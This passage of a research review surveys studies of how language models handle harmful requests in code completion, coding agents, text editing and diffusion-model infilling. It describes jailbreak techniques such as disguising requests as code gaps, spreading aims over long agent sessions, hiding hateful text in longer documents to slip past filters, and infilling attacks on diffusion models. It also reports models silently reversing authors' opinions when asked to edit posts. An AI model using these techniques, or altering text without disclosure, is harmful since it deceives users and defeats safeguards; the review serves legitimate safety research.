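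The paper reports that the two coding models, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, resisted its disguised requests better than the five general models. On average, they complied with 57% of the disguised descriptions, compared with 88% for the general models. When a function was missing, the figures were 79% and 97%. When a block was missing, both groups almost always complied. The coding models' advantage was less consistent for plain requests, where they complied slightly more often than the general models when a function was missing.

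The coding models appeared safe partly because they wrote empty functions. When asked to write a program from a description, the two coding models gave 97 answers that agreed to help but left out the working code, while the five general models gave 16. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers gave the coding models special protection. That is possible, but they have only 7 and 13 billion parameters, so they may have been unable to write the program.

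### Programming requests in chat

A larger chat test gives little reason to think coding models are safer as a group. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 harmful programming requests, called Hammurabi's Code, and put them to 70 models. The requests concern malware, copyright infringement, and unfair or dangerous uses such as biased code. The three coding models ranked 20th, 49th and 62nd, with first place going to the model with the smallest share of harmful answers. How a developer trained a model evidently matters more than whether it specialises in code.

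In the malware tests, the models had more trouble judging some kinds of program than others. They answered close to half of the requests for remote access trojans, which let an attacker control someone else's computer. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the models failed to refuse, even though the prompts described an illicit use, because legitimate remote support programs work in much the same way. An autocomplete tool has even less information to judge by, because it may see only the code for the connection.

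Larger models gave harmful answers somewhat less often, but the correlation between size and the share of harmful answers was weak (−0.27). Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that companies able to train very large models may also spend more on safety. In a separate experiment with ten models, adjusting the randomness and related settings barely changed how harmful the answers were, so differences in these settings are unlikely to explain the large gaps between modes in the other studies.

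Hammurabi's Code measures a model's willingness to help, so an incomplete or broken malicious program scores the same as a working one, and an answer with a warning still counts as harmful. All the requests were chat messages, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to code completion.

Even within chat, refusal rates depend on whether the user wants an explanation or a program. Young and Moody studied thirteen coding models and found gaps between the two rates of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. With the largest gap, a model that refused 98% of requests for explanations would refuse only about 26% of requests for programs. Their review gives only the range, so it doesn't show how common large gaps are.

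This is the wrong way round if refusals should track the potential for harm. Young and Moody point out in *Code as a Weapon* that a reader given an explanation of a keylogger must still build one, while a compliant coding model can return one that runs. They also argue in their first prompt bank that refusing explanations hinders the teachers, researchers and defenders who need them. A model could therefore refuse to explain malware to a security student and still write it when asked.

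Combining prompt collections can hide which prompts test code completion. Young and Moody's enlarged set classifies all 473 RMCBench prompts as requests to turn text into code, although 191 of them supply code. A single refusal rate for the whole set would mix requests to write code from a description, fill gaps in code and translate code, which the models in the original test treated very differently.

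### Coding agents and the files around them

Coding agents can receive harmful requests in more forms than autocomplete tools can. RedCode, a set of tests for coding agents, compares risky operations described in ordinary language with the same kind of operations given as code. Published summaries of the results contradict each other. Young and Moody report that agents rejected the descriptions less often than the code, while Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, report that agents accepted the code more readily. Until someone resolves this by checking the original results, RedCode is poor support for a claim that either form is safer.

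*Breaking the Code* (2025) describes JAWS-Bench, which varies how much code an agent starts with. The agent must write a whole program in an empty workspace, complete a single malicious file with a part missing, or fill in one missing function in a project of several files. According to Kumar and Maple, agents were more vulnerable when the workspace contained more code.

The single-file setting reuses the RMCBench tasks that ask models to complete or translate malicious code. Chat models without agent tools already refused those tasks much less often than requests that described malicious code in words. The greater vulnerability may therefore come from the supplied code as much as from the agent's ability to edit files. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the same model the same incomplete file once in chat and once in an agent's workspace.

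### Copilot's coding agent in 2026

Kumar and Maple, of the Alan Turing Institute, came closer to a matched test. They gave the same 204 harmful prompts to four models in the same product with the same settings, and varied how the request reached the model. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The prompts came from three public collections. Hammurabi's Code supplied 78, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which cover harmful requests more generally, supplied 75 and 51.

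In the three single-step conditions, Kumar and Maple sent the prompt as a chat message, had the agent read it from a data file and answer it, or asked the agent to write the harmful content into a code file. An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it was specific and usable and did what the prompt asked. Partial answers and answers that contained only general discussion or warnings counted as failures.

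Each of the three conditions produced 8 successes in 816 attempts, or about 1%. In every condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered two and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered four. All of these prompts came from Hammurabi's Code, and the models answered none from HarmBench or AdvBench.

The numbers are large enough to rule out a big effect from the single edit. The counts alone don't show whether the same eight prompts succeeded in chat and in the edit, but at most 16 of the 816 pairs could have had different outcomes. The standard error of the difference is then at most

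√16 / 816 ≈ 0.005

so the 95% interval extends no more than about 1 percentage point either side of zero. It would be somewhat wider after allowing for the fact that the four models shared the same prompts. Even so, a drop like the 29 points in RMCBench would have been obvious.

In some cases the agent replied that it could not change the code to produce harmful responses, which is further evidence that its refusals applied to editing. It treated writing harmful content into a file as no more acceptable than giving it in a reply.

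When Kumar and Maple spread the same aims over a longer development session, all four models produced the harmful content for all 204 prompts.

This failure deserves as much weight as the success with single edits, because the product and the models were the same and the strict scoring didn't count every non-refusal as harmful. Two experts, who did not know which model had written each answer, independently judged all 816 outputs to be successes. Their agreement is less informative than it looks, because every output came from the long sessions. Including some refusals and harmless answers would have shown how reliably the experts could distinguish these from successes.

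Kumar and Maple conclude that the development workflow caused the failure. Their single-step conditions make it unlikely that the prompts alone, or placing them in a file, would have been enough to cause it. But a long session differs from a single edit in several ways, including its length and the amount of work already under way. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered, or whether a long conversation without coding would have had the same effect.

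In the two results, refusals in chat were a good predictor of how the agent handled single edits, but not of how it behaved in longer sessions. The agent also wrote the harmful content into files, so a test that examined only its replies could have missed it.

There are other reasons for caution about the 99% refusal rate. The prompts are public, and developers may have trained their models on them or on similar ones. Hammurabi's Code, the only collection to produce any successes, is also the only one written specifically about programming. The study included no harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, so it can't show how many ordinary requests the agent would have refused. The researchers also couldn't control Copilot's hidden instructions and filters, and some of the refusals may have depended on them.

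### What a change of format explains

The 2026 results show that changing the format does not necessarily get past a recent model's safeguards. They do not establish that newer training has solved the problem found in 2024, because the 2024 and 2026 tests also differed in how clearly they stated the harmful aim.

The user's request in the single edit contained the harmful prompt, whereas the instruction for the RMCBench gaps was to complete some code, and the model had to infer the harm largely from that code. The older models had already refused much less often when danger words were removed from a description. A newer model might refuse an edit that openly asks for ransomware but still fill in a missing function in a ransomware program. Testing the four newer models on the RMCBench gaps would show how much of the improvement remains when the harmful aim is less obvious.

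Copilot's agent also has a chat turn where it can refuse, and inline completion does not. This difference can explain only part of the pattern, because the models in RMCBench also had a chat turn and still rarely refused code requests. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' search-and-replace infilling, which relies on a chat model's refusal training.

Cheng and colleagues needed an added element to get high success rates against the autocomplete tools, which may have had weaker safety training than the chat models of the time. Their results are best understood as the failure of two particular products under attack, and do not prove that every model fails when it completes text at a cursor.

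For a developer building an agent on one of the four 2026 models, a single openly harmful edit is less of a concern than a long session. For tools that fill gaps in code, the strongest evidence still suggests a large drop in refusals, but that evidence comes from tests of models released between 2023 and early 2025.

### Products and versions tested

The table lists what each study tested. The exact versions matter because companies can replace a model or add a filter without changing the product's name.

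| Study | Models and products | Form of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, and nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters | Descriptions, gaps and translation in chat |
| Cheng and colleagues | Copilot 1.211.0, Amazon Q 1.12.0, and versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024 | Inline completion, and the same attacks in chat |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Five general models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and two coding models | Descriptions and gaps marked by placeholders |
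| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | 70 models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini | Requests in chat |
| Kumar and Maple | Copilot Chat 0.30.3 in Visual Studio Code 1.103.0, with two Claude and two Gemini models, from April to June 2026 | Chat, file reading, single edits and longer sessions |

Copilot's inline completion has changed since Cheng and colleagues tested it, and GitHub's later training of its completion model could have made the tool's responses to harmful text more or less safe. The 99.4% figure and any reassurance from the 7.5% figure therefore apply to a past version.

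None of these five studies tested next-edit suggestions. Results for Copilot's agent are a poor substitute because the agent receives an instruction and can explain a refusal, while a next-edit model receives recent changes to a file and either suggests an edit or suggests nothing. A test of next-edit suggestions would need both harmful and harmless sequences of edits, and would have to score the absence of a suggestion separately from a failure to predict the next change.

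*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) examines what happens when a developer makes a harmless request but the surrounding code contains instructions to write insecure code. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, often followed these instructions regardless of where they came from. Base and instruction-tuned models did so at statistically equivalent rates, and neither a model's size nor its specialisation in code explained the results.

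That study measures insecure code, which a model may write without detecting a harmful request, so it doesn't show how often the same models would refuse to complete malware. It suggests that ordinary instruction tuning may do little to make a model check what it reads in a file. *Hidden in the Comments* leaves closed models and those with extensive safety training for future work, though many commercial coding tools now depend on such models.

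## What tests of text editing have found

Most chat models will translate, summarise or polish at least some harmful text, and newer models are not reliably stricter than older ones. How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text, but the most detailed study measured that only roughly. A second 2026 study found that models asked to improve a social-media post sometimes reversed the author's opinion.

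### Nine tasks on harmful passages

Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when a task contains harmful text, and they tested how often models fail to stop. They used an uncensored model, one trained to comply with any request, to write harmful questions in ten categories and five answers to each question. OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that labels harmful text by category, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, and these became the test passages, averaging about 311 tokens. Two annotators checked 400 of them and, after discussing their disagreements, labelled all 400 harmful.

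Chu and colleagues combined each passage with nine instructions that are harmless in themselves. In three, the model reworks the passage by translating, polishing or summarising it. In another three, it draws partly on its own knowledge to extend the passage, explain it or turn it into a story. In the last three, it relies mainly on that knowledge to write posts about an invented ethnic group on the passage's topic, write such posts in the passage's style, or suggest how to spread the passage's content to the public. Nine models each gave 12,213 responses, which the Moderation API labelled as harmful or harmless.

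The main measure is the harmful response rate. If a model translates all 1,357 passages and the filter flags 700 of the translations, the rate is 700 / 1,357 ≈ 0.52. A second measure counts how many of the nine tasks produced a harmful response for a given passage. For the third, groundedness, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely a harmful response follows the supplied passage. The table gives averages over the nine models.

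| Task | Harmful response rate | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarising | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explaining | 0.352 | 4.94 |
| Writing a story | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Polishing | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Extending | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Suggesting how to spread it | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Writing posts in its style | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Writing posts on its topic | 0.071 | 3.19 |

The models differed even more than the tasks. Averaged over the nine tasks, the rates of harmful responses were 0.448 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.438 for Qwen3, 0.432 for Vicuna, 0.389 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.355 for GPT-5.2, 0.217 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.118 for Gemma, 0.087 for Llama 2 and 0.043 for Llama 3. Llama 3 had the lowest rate, and even that figure may be too high. The paper also reports 0.178 harmful responses per passage for this model, which over nine tasks implies a rate of about 0.020.

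GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than GPT-4 Turbo, which Chu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models are not necessarily safer. The results are more mixed by category. This table shows, for each category, the average number of the nine tasks that produced a harmful response for a passage.

| Category of passage | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 3.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
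| Other violence | 1.6 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Sexual content | 3.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Statements of intent to self-harm | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Harassment with threats | 0.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Hate | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The two violence categories account for about half of the net increase from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's published policy allows a model to transform gore that the user supplies, so part of the increase may be intended. The policy explains the increases on threats and self-harm instructions less convincingly, because polishing or extending such texts can make them more dangerous.

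Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful responses over eight times as often when the text stated an intent to self-harm as when it gave instructions for self-harm. A model might behave this way if it considered how each text could be used, since a relative or crisis worker may need a statement of intent translated. GPT-5.2 did not distinguish between the two categories.

### How much new harm the outputs contain

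Groundedness was above 4.9 out of 5 for translating, polishing and summarising, so the "harmful responses" in these tasks were almost entirely the user's own material in another form. The Moderation API had flagged every passage before the test began, so it would probably flag a faithful translation too. The translation rate, which reached 0.956 for Qwen3, therefore mainly shows how often the models translated the text as asked.

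Of the 1,357 passages, 557 (41%) depict violence, contain sexual material or express an intention to self-harm. A faithful translation may be the right response to many of these. Chu and colleagues write that over-rejection does not occur in their work because all of their passages are severe violations. But the test included no harmless passages, so it could not have detected false refusals of ordinary documents.

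Some of the more worrying results come from tasks with lower rates of harmful responses. When asked to suggest ways of spreading hateful material to the public, models produced harmful responses 14.5% of the time. Such suggestions give the user something new, so this instruction probably does not belong among the harmless tasks. Extending a passage, which had a rate of 26.8%, can also add new material. High groundedness does not rule this out, because a response can be consistent with the passage and still go beyond it.

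Gemini 3 Pro's style-writing results are the clearest sign of new harmful text. The filter flagged 41.4% of its posts about the invented ethnic group, and their groundedness was only 1.8, so the model had supplied most of the content. This contradicts the paper's discussion, which gives rates below 1% for style and topic writing in every model except Vicuna. The results also show style-writing rates of 11.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.2% for GPT-5.2.

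The labels are another source of uncertainty. On 600 responses, the Moderation API agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time, so small differences between tasks, such as 0.319 for polishing and 0.325 for story writing, mean little. The API also labelled translations in Chinese and most other outputs in English, and its accuracy may differ between the two languages. Chu and colleagues used human labels in their follow-up experiments because they found the automatic ones too unreliable.

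A separate problem is that the machine-written passages came from a small uncensored model with 7 billion parameters, and their instructions may not work. The annotators judged only whether the passages were harmful, and translating instructions that don't work does little damage. Chu and colleagues did check whether machine writing affected the results by comparing 184 real posts from the forum 4chan with machine-written versions of the same posts. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewritten ones, and the other models' differences were also small. This is good evidence that the style of machine writing made little difference, but the comparison didn't test the effect of content because both versions of a post had the same meaning.

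Chu and colleagues caution that their rates are not estimates of how often such cases occur in practice. Their results show that many models will process text that a moderation filter rejects, but not how much harm this adds.

### Older tests of summarising and translating

An earlier study, *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (2023), found that Llama 2 models summarised harmful documents more often than they translated them, whereas Chu and colleagues found a higher rate for translation. Fu, Li and colleagues collected 6,985 harmful documents by attacking two chat models, then asked the Llama 2 models to process them. Llama-2-7B summarised 26.0% of the documents and translated 7.7%. Llama-2-13B summarised 28.5% and translated 10.5%.

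Fu and colleagues used a list of typical refusal phrases to count how often a model performed the task instead of refusing. Chu and colleagues instead counted harmful outputs, averaged over nine models, several of which seldom refuse. When a model seldom refuses, its rate depends mostly on how much of the passage the task preserves, and a translation keeps all of it while a summary drops some. For a model that refuses often, such as Llama 2, the rate depends on which tasks it refuses. This difference between the studies probably explains much of the reversal, although the documents differed too.

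Llama 2's refusals did not match how harmful its outputs were. Summaries, translations and texts with corrected capitalisation all kept much of the harmful content, yet the model refused translation most and summarising least. It also refused tasks that add almost nothing to the text. Llama-2-7B corrected the capitalisation of only 16.1% of the documents and sorted only 12.7% by topic. Fu and colleagues treat low completion rates as strong safety even on these tasks, where refusing prevents little harm.

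Llama-2-7B was also more likely to perform a task on a harmful document after it had already performed a different one, and the rate at which it translated such documents rose from 7.7% to 29.2%. This resembles the tendency of models to continue whatever is under way. A test with one request per conversation can therefore make an editing tool look safer than it is in a longer session.

Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because refusal training covers far fewer kinds of task than instruction tuning does. Chu and colleagues later read 500 examples from a public Anthropic safety-training dataset and found none that resembled translation, which gives the explanation some support. A follow-up, *Cross-Task Defense* (2024), reports that training on harmful documents paired with ordinary tasks made models handle such documents more safely but also made the models somewhat less useful.

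### Asking for a safety check first

If models process harmful text because they attend to the task and not the content, asking them to look at the content should help. Chu and colleagues tested this by asking six of the older models to translate 94 hateful passages. In one version of the prompt, the model had to check the passage for violations before translating it.

The check cut the harmful response rate to below 0.05 for five of the six models, and from 1.00 to 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Telling the models to skip the check changed little, except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 0.23. In at least 93.5% of cases, the models acted on their own verdicts, refusing after calling a passage harmful and going ahead after calling it harmless. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can tell harmful from harmless content but don't always use this ability.

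The drop in harmful responses supports the idea that attention to the task weakens refusals. It is weaker evidence that the models can distinguish harmful from harmless content, because all 94 passages were harmful and a model that labelled every text harmful would have scored perfectly. The instruction to check may also have implied that a refusal was welcome.

A test with both kinds of content gives less reason for confidence. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) put 1,442 harmful requests to 13 models in several forms. When asked directly, no model gave harmful answers more than 2.7% of the time. The models did far worse at judging answers supplied to them. In one task, they had to label a single answer to a harmful request as safe or unsafe, and half of the answers were safe. Error rates ranged from 7.7% to 50.1%, while random guessing would give about 50%.

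Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows the contrast most clearly. It gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the direct questions but misjudged 43.0% of the supplied answers, and its error rate rose to 68.2% when it had to explain its reasoning first. It was also among the five models whose rate fell below 0.05 in the safety-check experiment, so its success there may owe more to caution than to good judgement.

Mou and colleagues did not test editing, and some of the errors they counted were refusals to answer the question. Their results are still relevant to editing tools, because a model that edits a text has to judge content it did not write, and a low rate of harmful answers in chat is poor evidence that it can.

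In another experiment, Chu and colleagues asked models to write posts about an invented person, based either on the supplied hateful passage alone or on the passage and the model's own knowledge. The aim was the same in both versions. Restricting the model to the passage raised the harmful response rate by 0.32 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.23 for Vicuna, 0.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.09 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful responses in either version. The increases in the other four models are consistent with refusal training that concentrates on content a model produces on its own rather than on material the user supplies.

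### Harmful passages inside longer documents

People often give editing tools whole documents, of which only a short part may be harmful. Chu and colleagues varied the share of hateful text in documents of about 1,000 tokens. Lowering the share from 100% to 10% raised the harmful response rate for translation by 0.49 for Gemma, 0.34 for Llama 2, 0.32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.29 for Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything at any share.

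Some of this change may be reasonable. A long news report that quotes one hateful paragraph is more likely than a page of pure abuse to come from a journalist, and a translator who dropped the quotation would damage the report. In the test, though, the harmless text was unrelated to the hateful part, so neither reason for leniency applied.

Length alone mattered less. When Chu and colleagues lengthened a document by repeating the same passage, the rate barely changed for four models, but it rose by up to 0.08 for Llama 2 and 0.21 for Llama 3 as the text approached their maximum input length. Fu and colleagues had found that Llama 2 processed long harmful documents more often than short ones on most tasks, but their long and short documents also differed in content.

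Surrounding text had a much greater effect on outside filters, separate programs that screen the user's text before it reaches the model. Chu and colleagues tested OpenAI's Moderation API and three versions of Meta's Llama Guard on the 94 hateful passages, first alone and then among ordinary news text. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 still produced a harmful translation with each filter in place. In the last column, the filter screened the document in pieces of up to 300 words.

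| Filter | Passage alone | Inside a longer document | Longer document, screened in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The three Llama Guard filters missed most of the hateful text in longer documents, while the Moderation API missed little. The Moderation API's results with Qwen3 contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that detection fell by at least 0.25 for all four filters. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 92 of the 94 long documents, so it translates at least that many when they aren't blocked. With the Moderation API, it produced only 5, so the API must have blocked at least 87 documents, or 93%.

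The Moderation API had an advantage in this comparison because it had selected the passages. A filter that has already flagged a passage is likely to flag the same words again in a separate piece. Passages chosen by human readers would make a fairer test, as would passages from other categories, since all 94 were hateful.

Screening in pieces helped all three versions of Llama Guard. But a filter that sees each paragraph separately lacks the context that might show that a slur is a quotation. Chu and colleagues ran no harmless documents through the filters, so their results don't show how many history essays or court reports the stricter screening would wrongly block.

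### Edits that reverse the author's view

A model can also make mistakes when editing text that few people would call dangerous. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people use a model to improve posts on contested subjects. Nine models were told to keep the author's voice and meaning while editing real Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Five automatic classifiers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit.

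The models rarely refused, with rates from 0.32% for Qwen3-32B to 8.89% for gpt-oss-20b, and eight of the nine models stayed below 2%. Two features of the study may have lowered these rates. Tsirtsis and colleagues started each answer with fixed words or told the model to begin with them, and fixed openings can suppress refusals. They also counted any output that could itself be a post as a valid edit, even if it moralised about the original.

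Many of the edits reversed the post's stance. When gemma-3-12b-it edited posts against feminism, the classifiers judged 60.8% of the results to be in favour of it. Only 0.4% of edits made the opposite change. The table shows both figures for a selection of the models.

| Model | Against feminism, edited to in favour | In favour of feminism, edited to against |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 60.8% | 0.4% |
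| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 41.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% | 4.0% |

Feminism was an extreme case. For gemma-3-12b-it, 56.7% of posts that denied climate change also changed sides, but the rate for posts on Donald Trump was about 8% in each direction. On atheism, the model moved 19.3% of favourable posts to the opposing side and only 1.3% of opposing posts to the favourable side.

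The classifiers are imperfect, with an accuracy of 81.6% on feminism. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only original posts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so the remaining errors are in the labels of the edited versions. Random errors would not produce such a one-sided pattern, but a systematic error could, for example if the classifiers labelled cheerful, polished wording as favourable regardless of its content. Such an error could more easily explain the lower rates, such as 18.8% for gpt-5.6-luna, than the higher ones.

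The published examples show real reversals with more than one cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned a post that equated abortion with murder into one with a pro-choice hashtag. Qwen3-32B turned a post sneering at the idea of a woman over 60 as president into one praising experience. In both cases, the model seems to have replaced an opinion with a more agreeable one. Ministral turned a sarcastic post about melting ice into a sincere warning about the climate, which looks more like a failure to detect the sarcasm. The study did not measure how common each cause was.

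Even when an edit stayed on the author's side, it often moved the score. A post in favour of feminism went from 0.70 to 0.97 after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved it. The direction of these shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. The views a model gives in chat therefore don't reliably predict how it will edit.

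### Silent alteration as a separate failure

When a model silently alters a text, the result looks like what the user asked for, so they may not realize they need to look for help elsewhere, as they would after an open refusal. In *Deceptive Patterns of Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*, Benharrak, Zindulka and Buschek (2024) describe a deliberate form of this, in which a company designs an assistant to insert a changed opinion while improving a text. They warn that writers might later misremember the opinion as their own. The reversals that Tsirtsis and colleagues found occurred without any such design and despite an instruction to preserve the meaning.

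Safety tests usually record whether the model refused and whether its output was harmful. These measures would not detect this failure if, for example, a moderator asked for a translation of a hateful leaflet.

| What the model returns | Refusal? | Harmful output? | Does the moderator know what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faithful translation | No | Yes | Yes |
| An open refusal | Yes | No | Yes |
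| A milder version, with a note about the change | No | Usually no | Yes |
| A milder version, without a note | No | Usually no | No |

The silent change in the last row gets as good a score as the disclosed one and a better score than the faithful translation. A test of editing also needs to measure whether the output preserves the original's meaning and, if not, whether the model disclosed the change.

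Such a measure would make Chu and colleagues' results easier to interpret. Models gave harmful responses to 31.9% of requests to polish a passage, but the other 68.1% could be refusals, softened versions or harmful outputs that the filter missed. The annotators did see models decline to translate a passage and openly offer a politer version instead, which was sometimes still harmful.

How easily a user can catch a silent change depends on the task. Someone who wrote a two-sentence post will probably notice that it now argues the opposite, and Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversed posts out of their main analysis because people would be unlikely to publish them. Changes are harder to catch in a translation, because the user often can't read one of the two languages, and in a summary, because the user may not have read the document.

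The post-editing study does not show how models edit threats, fraud or dangerous instructions. Its posts were opinions, and only a few were offensive enough to draw a refusal. Models might alter text more often when it is more harmful, or they might openly refuse to edit it. Researchers could find out by repeating the study with the passages from Chu and colleagues and scoring each output for refusal, added harm and faithfulness.

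### Writing assistants inside products

All these tests used models directly, without the hidden instructions and filters of a finished product. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled their task on a LinkedIn feature that improved users' posts, but they wrote their own instructions, and LinkedIn has since discontinued the feature. Benharrak and colleagues do not claim that any product uses the patterns they describe.

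The closest thing to a product test examined a feature that explains posts rather than edits them. X, formerly Twitter, has a button that asks the Grok model to explain a post, and has published the button's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran those instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 statements from Grok. The statements supported the post's view more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38).

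Most of the difference came from one line in X's instructions, which told Grok to be truthful and to challenge mainstream narratives where necessary. Without that line, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment covered a single subject and posts from 2016, and it used Grok through its programming interface instead of the button itself. Still, it shows that one sentence in a product's hidden instructions can change how a model treats users' text. A company that adds an editing button therefore needs to test it with the company's own instructions in place, since results for the underlying model may not apply.

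## Diffusion language models, which can fill any position

Most language models write from left to right and need special training to fill gaps. A diffusion language model has no fixed writing order, so it answers a chat message the same way it fills a gap in a document. The best-known open diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, refuse most harmful requests in chat, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers got them to fill gaps in harmful texts in most attempts. Several groups have proposed fixes.

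### How masked diffusion works

In chat, the software gives the model the user's request followed by an answer made entirely of masks, which are placeholders for unknown tokens. The model then fills in the answer in rounds. In each round, it uses all the visible text to predict a token for every masked position at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about and leaves the other positions masked for the next round.

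Suppose a user asks for a six-word sentence about a dog and a ball, and the model keeps two words per round. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Stage | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (mask) | (mask) | (mask) | (mask) | (mask) | (mask) |
| Round 1, predictions | The 0.90 | dog 0.70 | had 0.30 | a 0.40 | new 0.25 | ball 0.85 |
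| Round 1, text kept | The | (mask) | (mask) | (mask) | (mask) | ball |
| Round 2, predictions | | dog 0.92 | chased 0.45 | the 0.80 | red 0.30 | |
| Round 2, text kept | The | dog | (mask) | the | (mask) | ball |
| Round 3, predictions | | | chased 0.65 | | red 0.40 | |
| Round 3, text kept | The | dog | chased | the | red | ball |

The model first predicted "had" for the third word, but with low confidence, so it left the position masked. By the third round, the surrounding words made "chased" the better choice. In the standard method, the model doesn't change a word once it has kept it.

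Training hides part of a text and teaches the model to restore it. For each text, the software picks a masking rate λ at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability λ. The loss is

loss = −(1/λ) × Σ log P(token i | visible text)

where the sum runs over the masked positions. Dividing by λ stops heavily masked texts from dominating. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.2 hides about 20 tokens and a rate of 0.8 hides about 80, and after the division both count as about 100. Because the rate varies, the model practises both with almost everything hidden, as at the start of an answer, and with only a few words missing, as in ordinary infilling.

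### Why a refusal may have nowhere to appear

To fill a gap, the caller supplies the known words and masks only the missing ones. In "The dog (mask) the ball", the word "chased" fits. In "The dog (mask) to the ball", "ran" fits better, although the words before the gap are the same. The rules of probability show how the text after a gap affects the choice:

P(middle | prefix, suffix) ∝ P(middle | prefix) × P(suffix | prefix, middle)

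A middle is likely if it follows naturally from the prefix and the suffix follows naturally from it. A refusal does badly on the second count. Suppose that with only the prefix visible, a model would refuse with probability 0.9 and complete a harmful text with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the suffix is 10,000 times as likely after a completion as after a refusal. With both sides visible, the chance of a refusal is

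0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

or less than 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and they assume a model that simply follows the patterns of ordinary text. Safety training can teach exceptions to those patterns, but only if it covers gaps.

If a model learned to refuse at the start of a reply and the caller has already filled those positions, the remaining masks are all in places where it did not learn to refuse. There can also be too few masks, since a gap of three tokens is too short for a sentence of refusal.

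The effect of safety training also fades as an answer fills up. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the base model on 150 harmful requests, using the same token-by-token measure that had revealed shallow safety alignment in left-to-right models. The safety-trained versions differed strongly from the base model in the first rounds and much less soon after, whether the answer was filled from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. A harmful document with a few gaps resembles an answer in its late rounds, when safety training has little effect on what the model writes.

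### What the vulnerability studies found

In *MASKFORGE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five open diffusion models on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. They compared direct requests with two attacks that use infilling: DIJA, published in 2025, and their own, which adapts to each request. The table shows how often each succeeded.

| Model | Direct request | DIJA | Adaptive attack |
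|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 27.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 26.2% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| LLaDA 2.0-mini | 19.1% | 20.7% | 78.0% |
| Dream | 8.7% | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| MMaDA | 62.3% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

The contrast was even greater on StrongREJECT, another collection. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the direct requests, so a chat test alone would have made it look almost perfectly safe, but DIJA succeeded on 83.1%.

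DIJA worked little better than a direct request on LLaDA 2.0-mini, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 78% of the time. The newer model evidently resists one form of infilling attack but is not safe at infilling in general. Infilling made less difference for MMaDA, which already complied with most direct requests.

These rates come from deliberate attacks. Jeung and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary infilling, in which they gave models a harmful answer with one sentence missing. On Dream, the attack success rate stayed above 60% after each of three common kinds of further training, including refusal training. As with the short gaps in malicious code, the user already had most of the harmful text, so the rate overstates how much the model added.

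### A2D: learning to stop at any position

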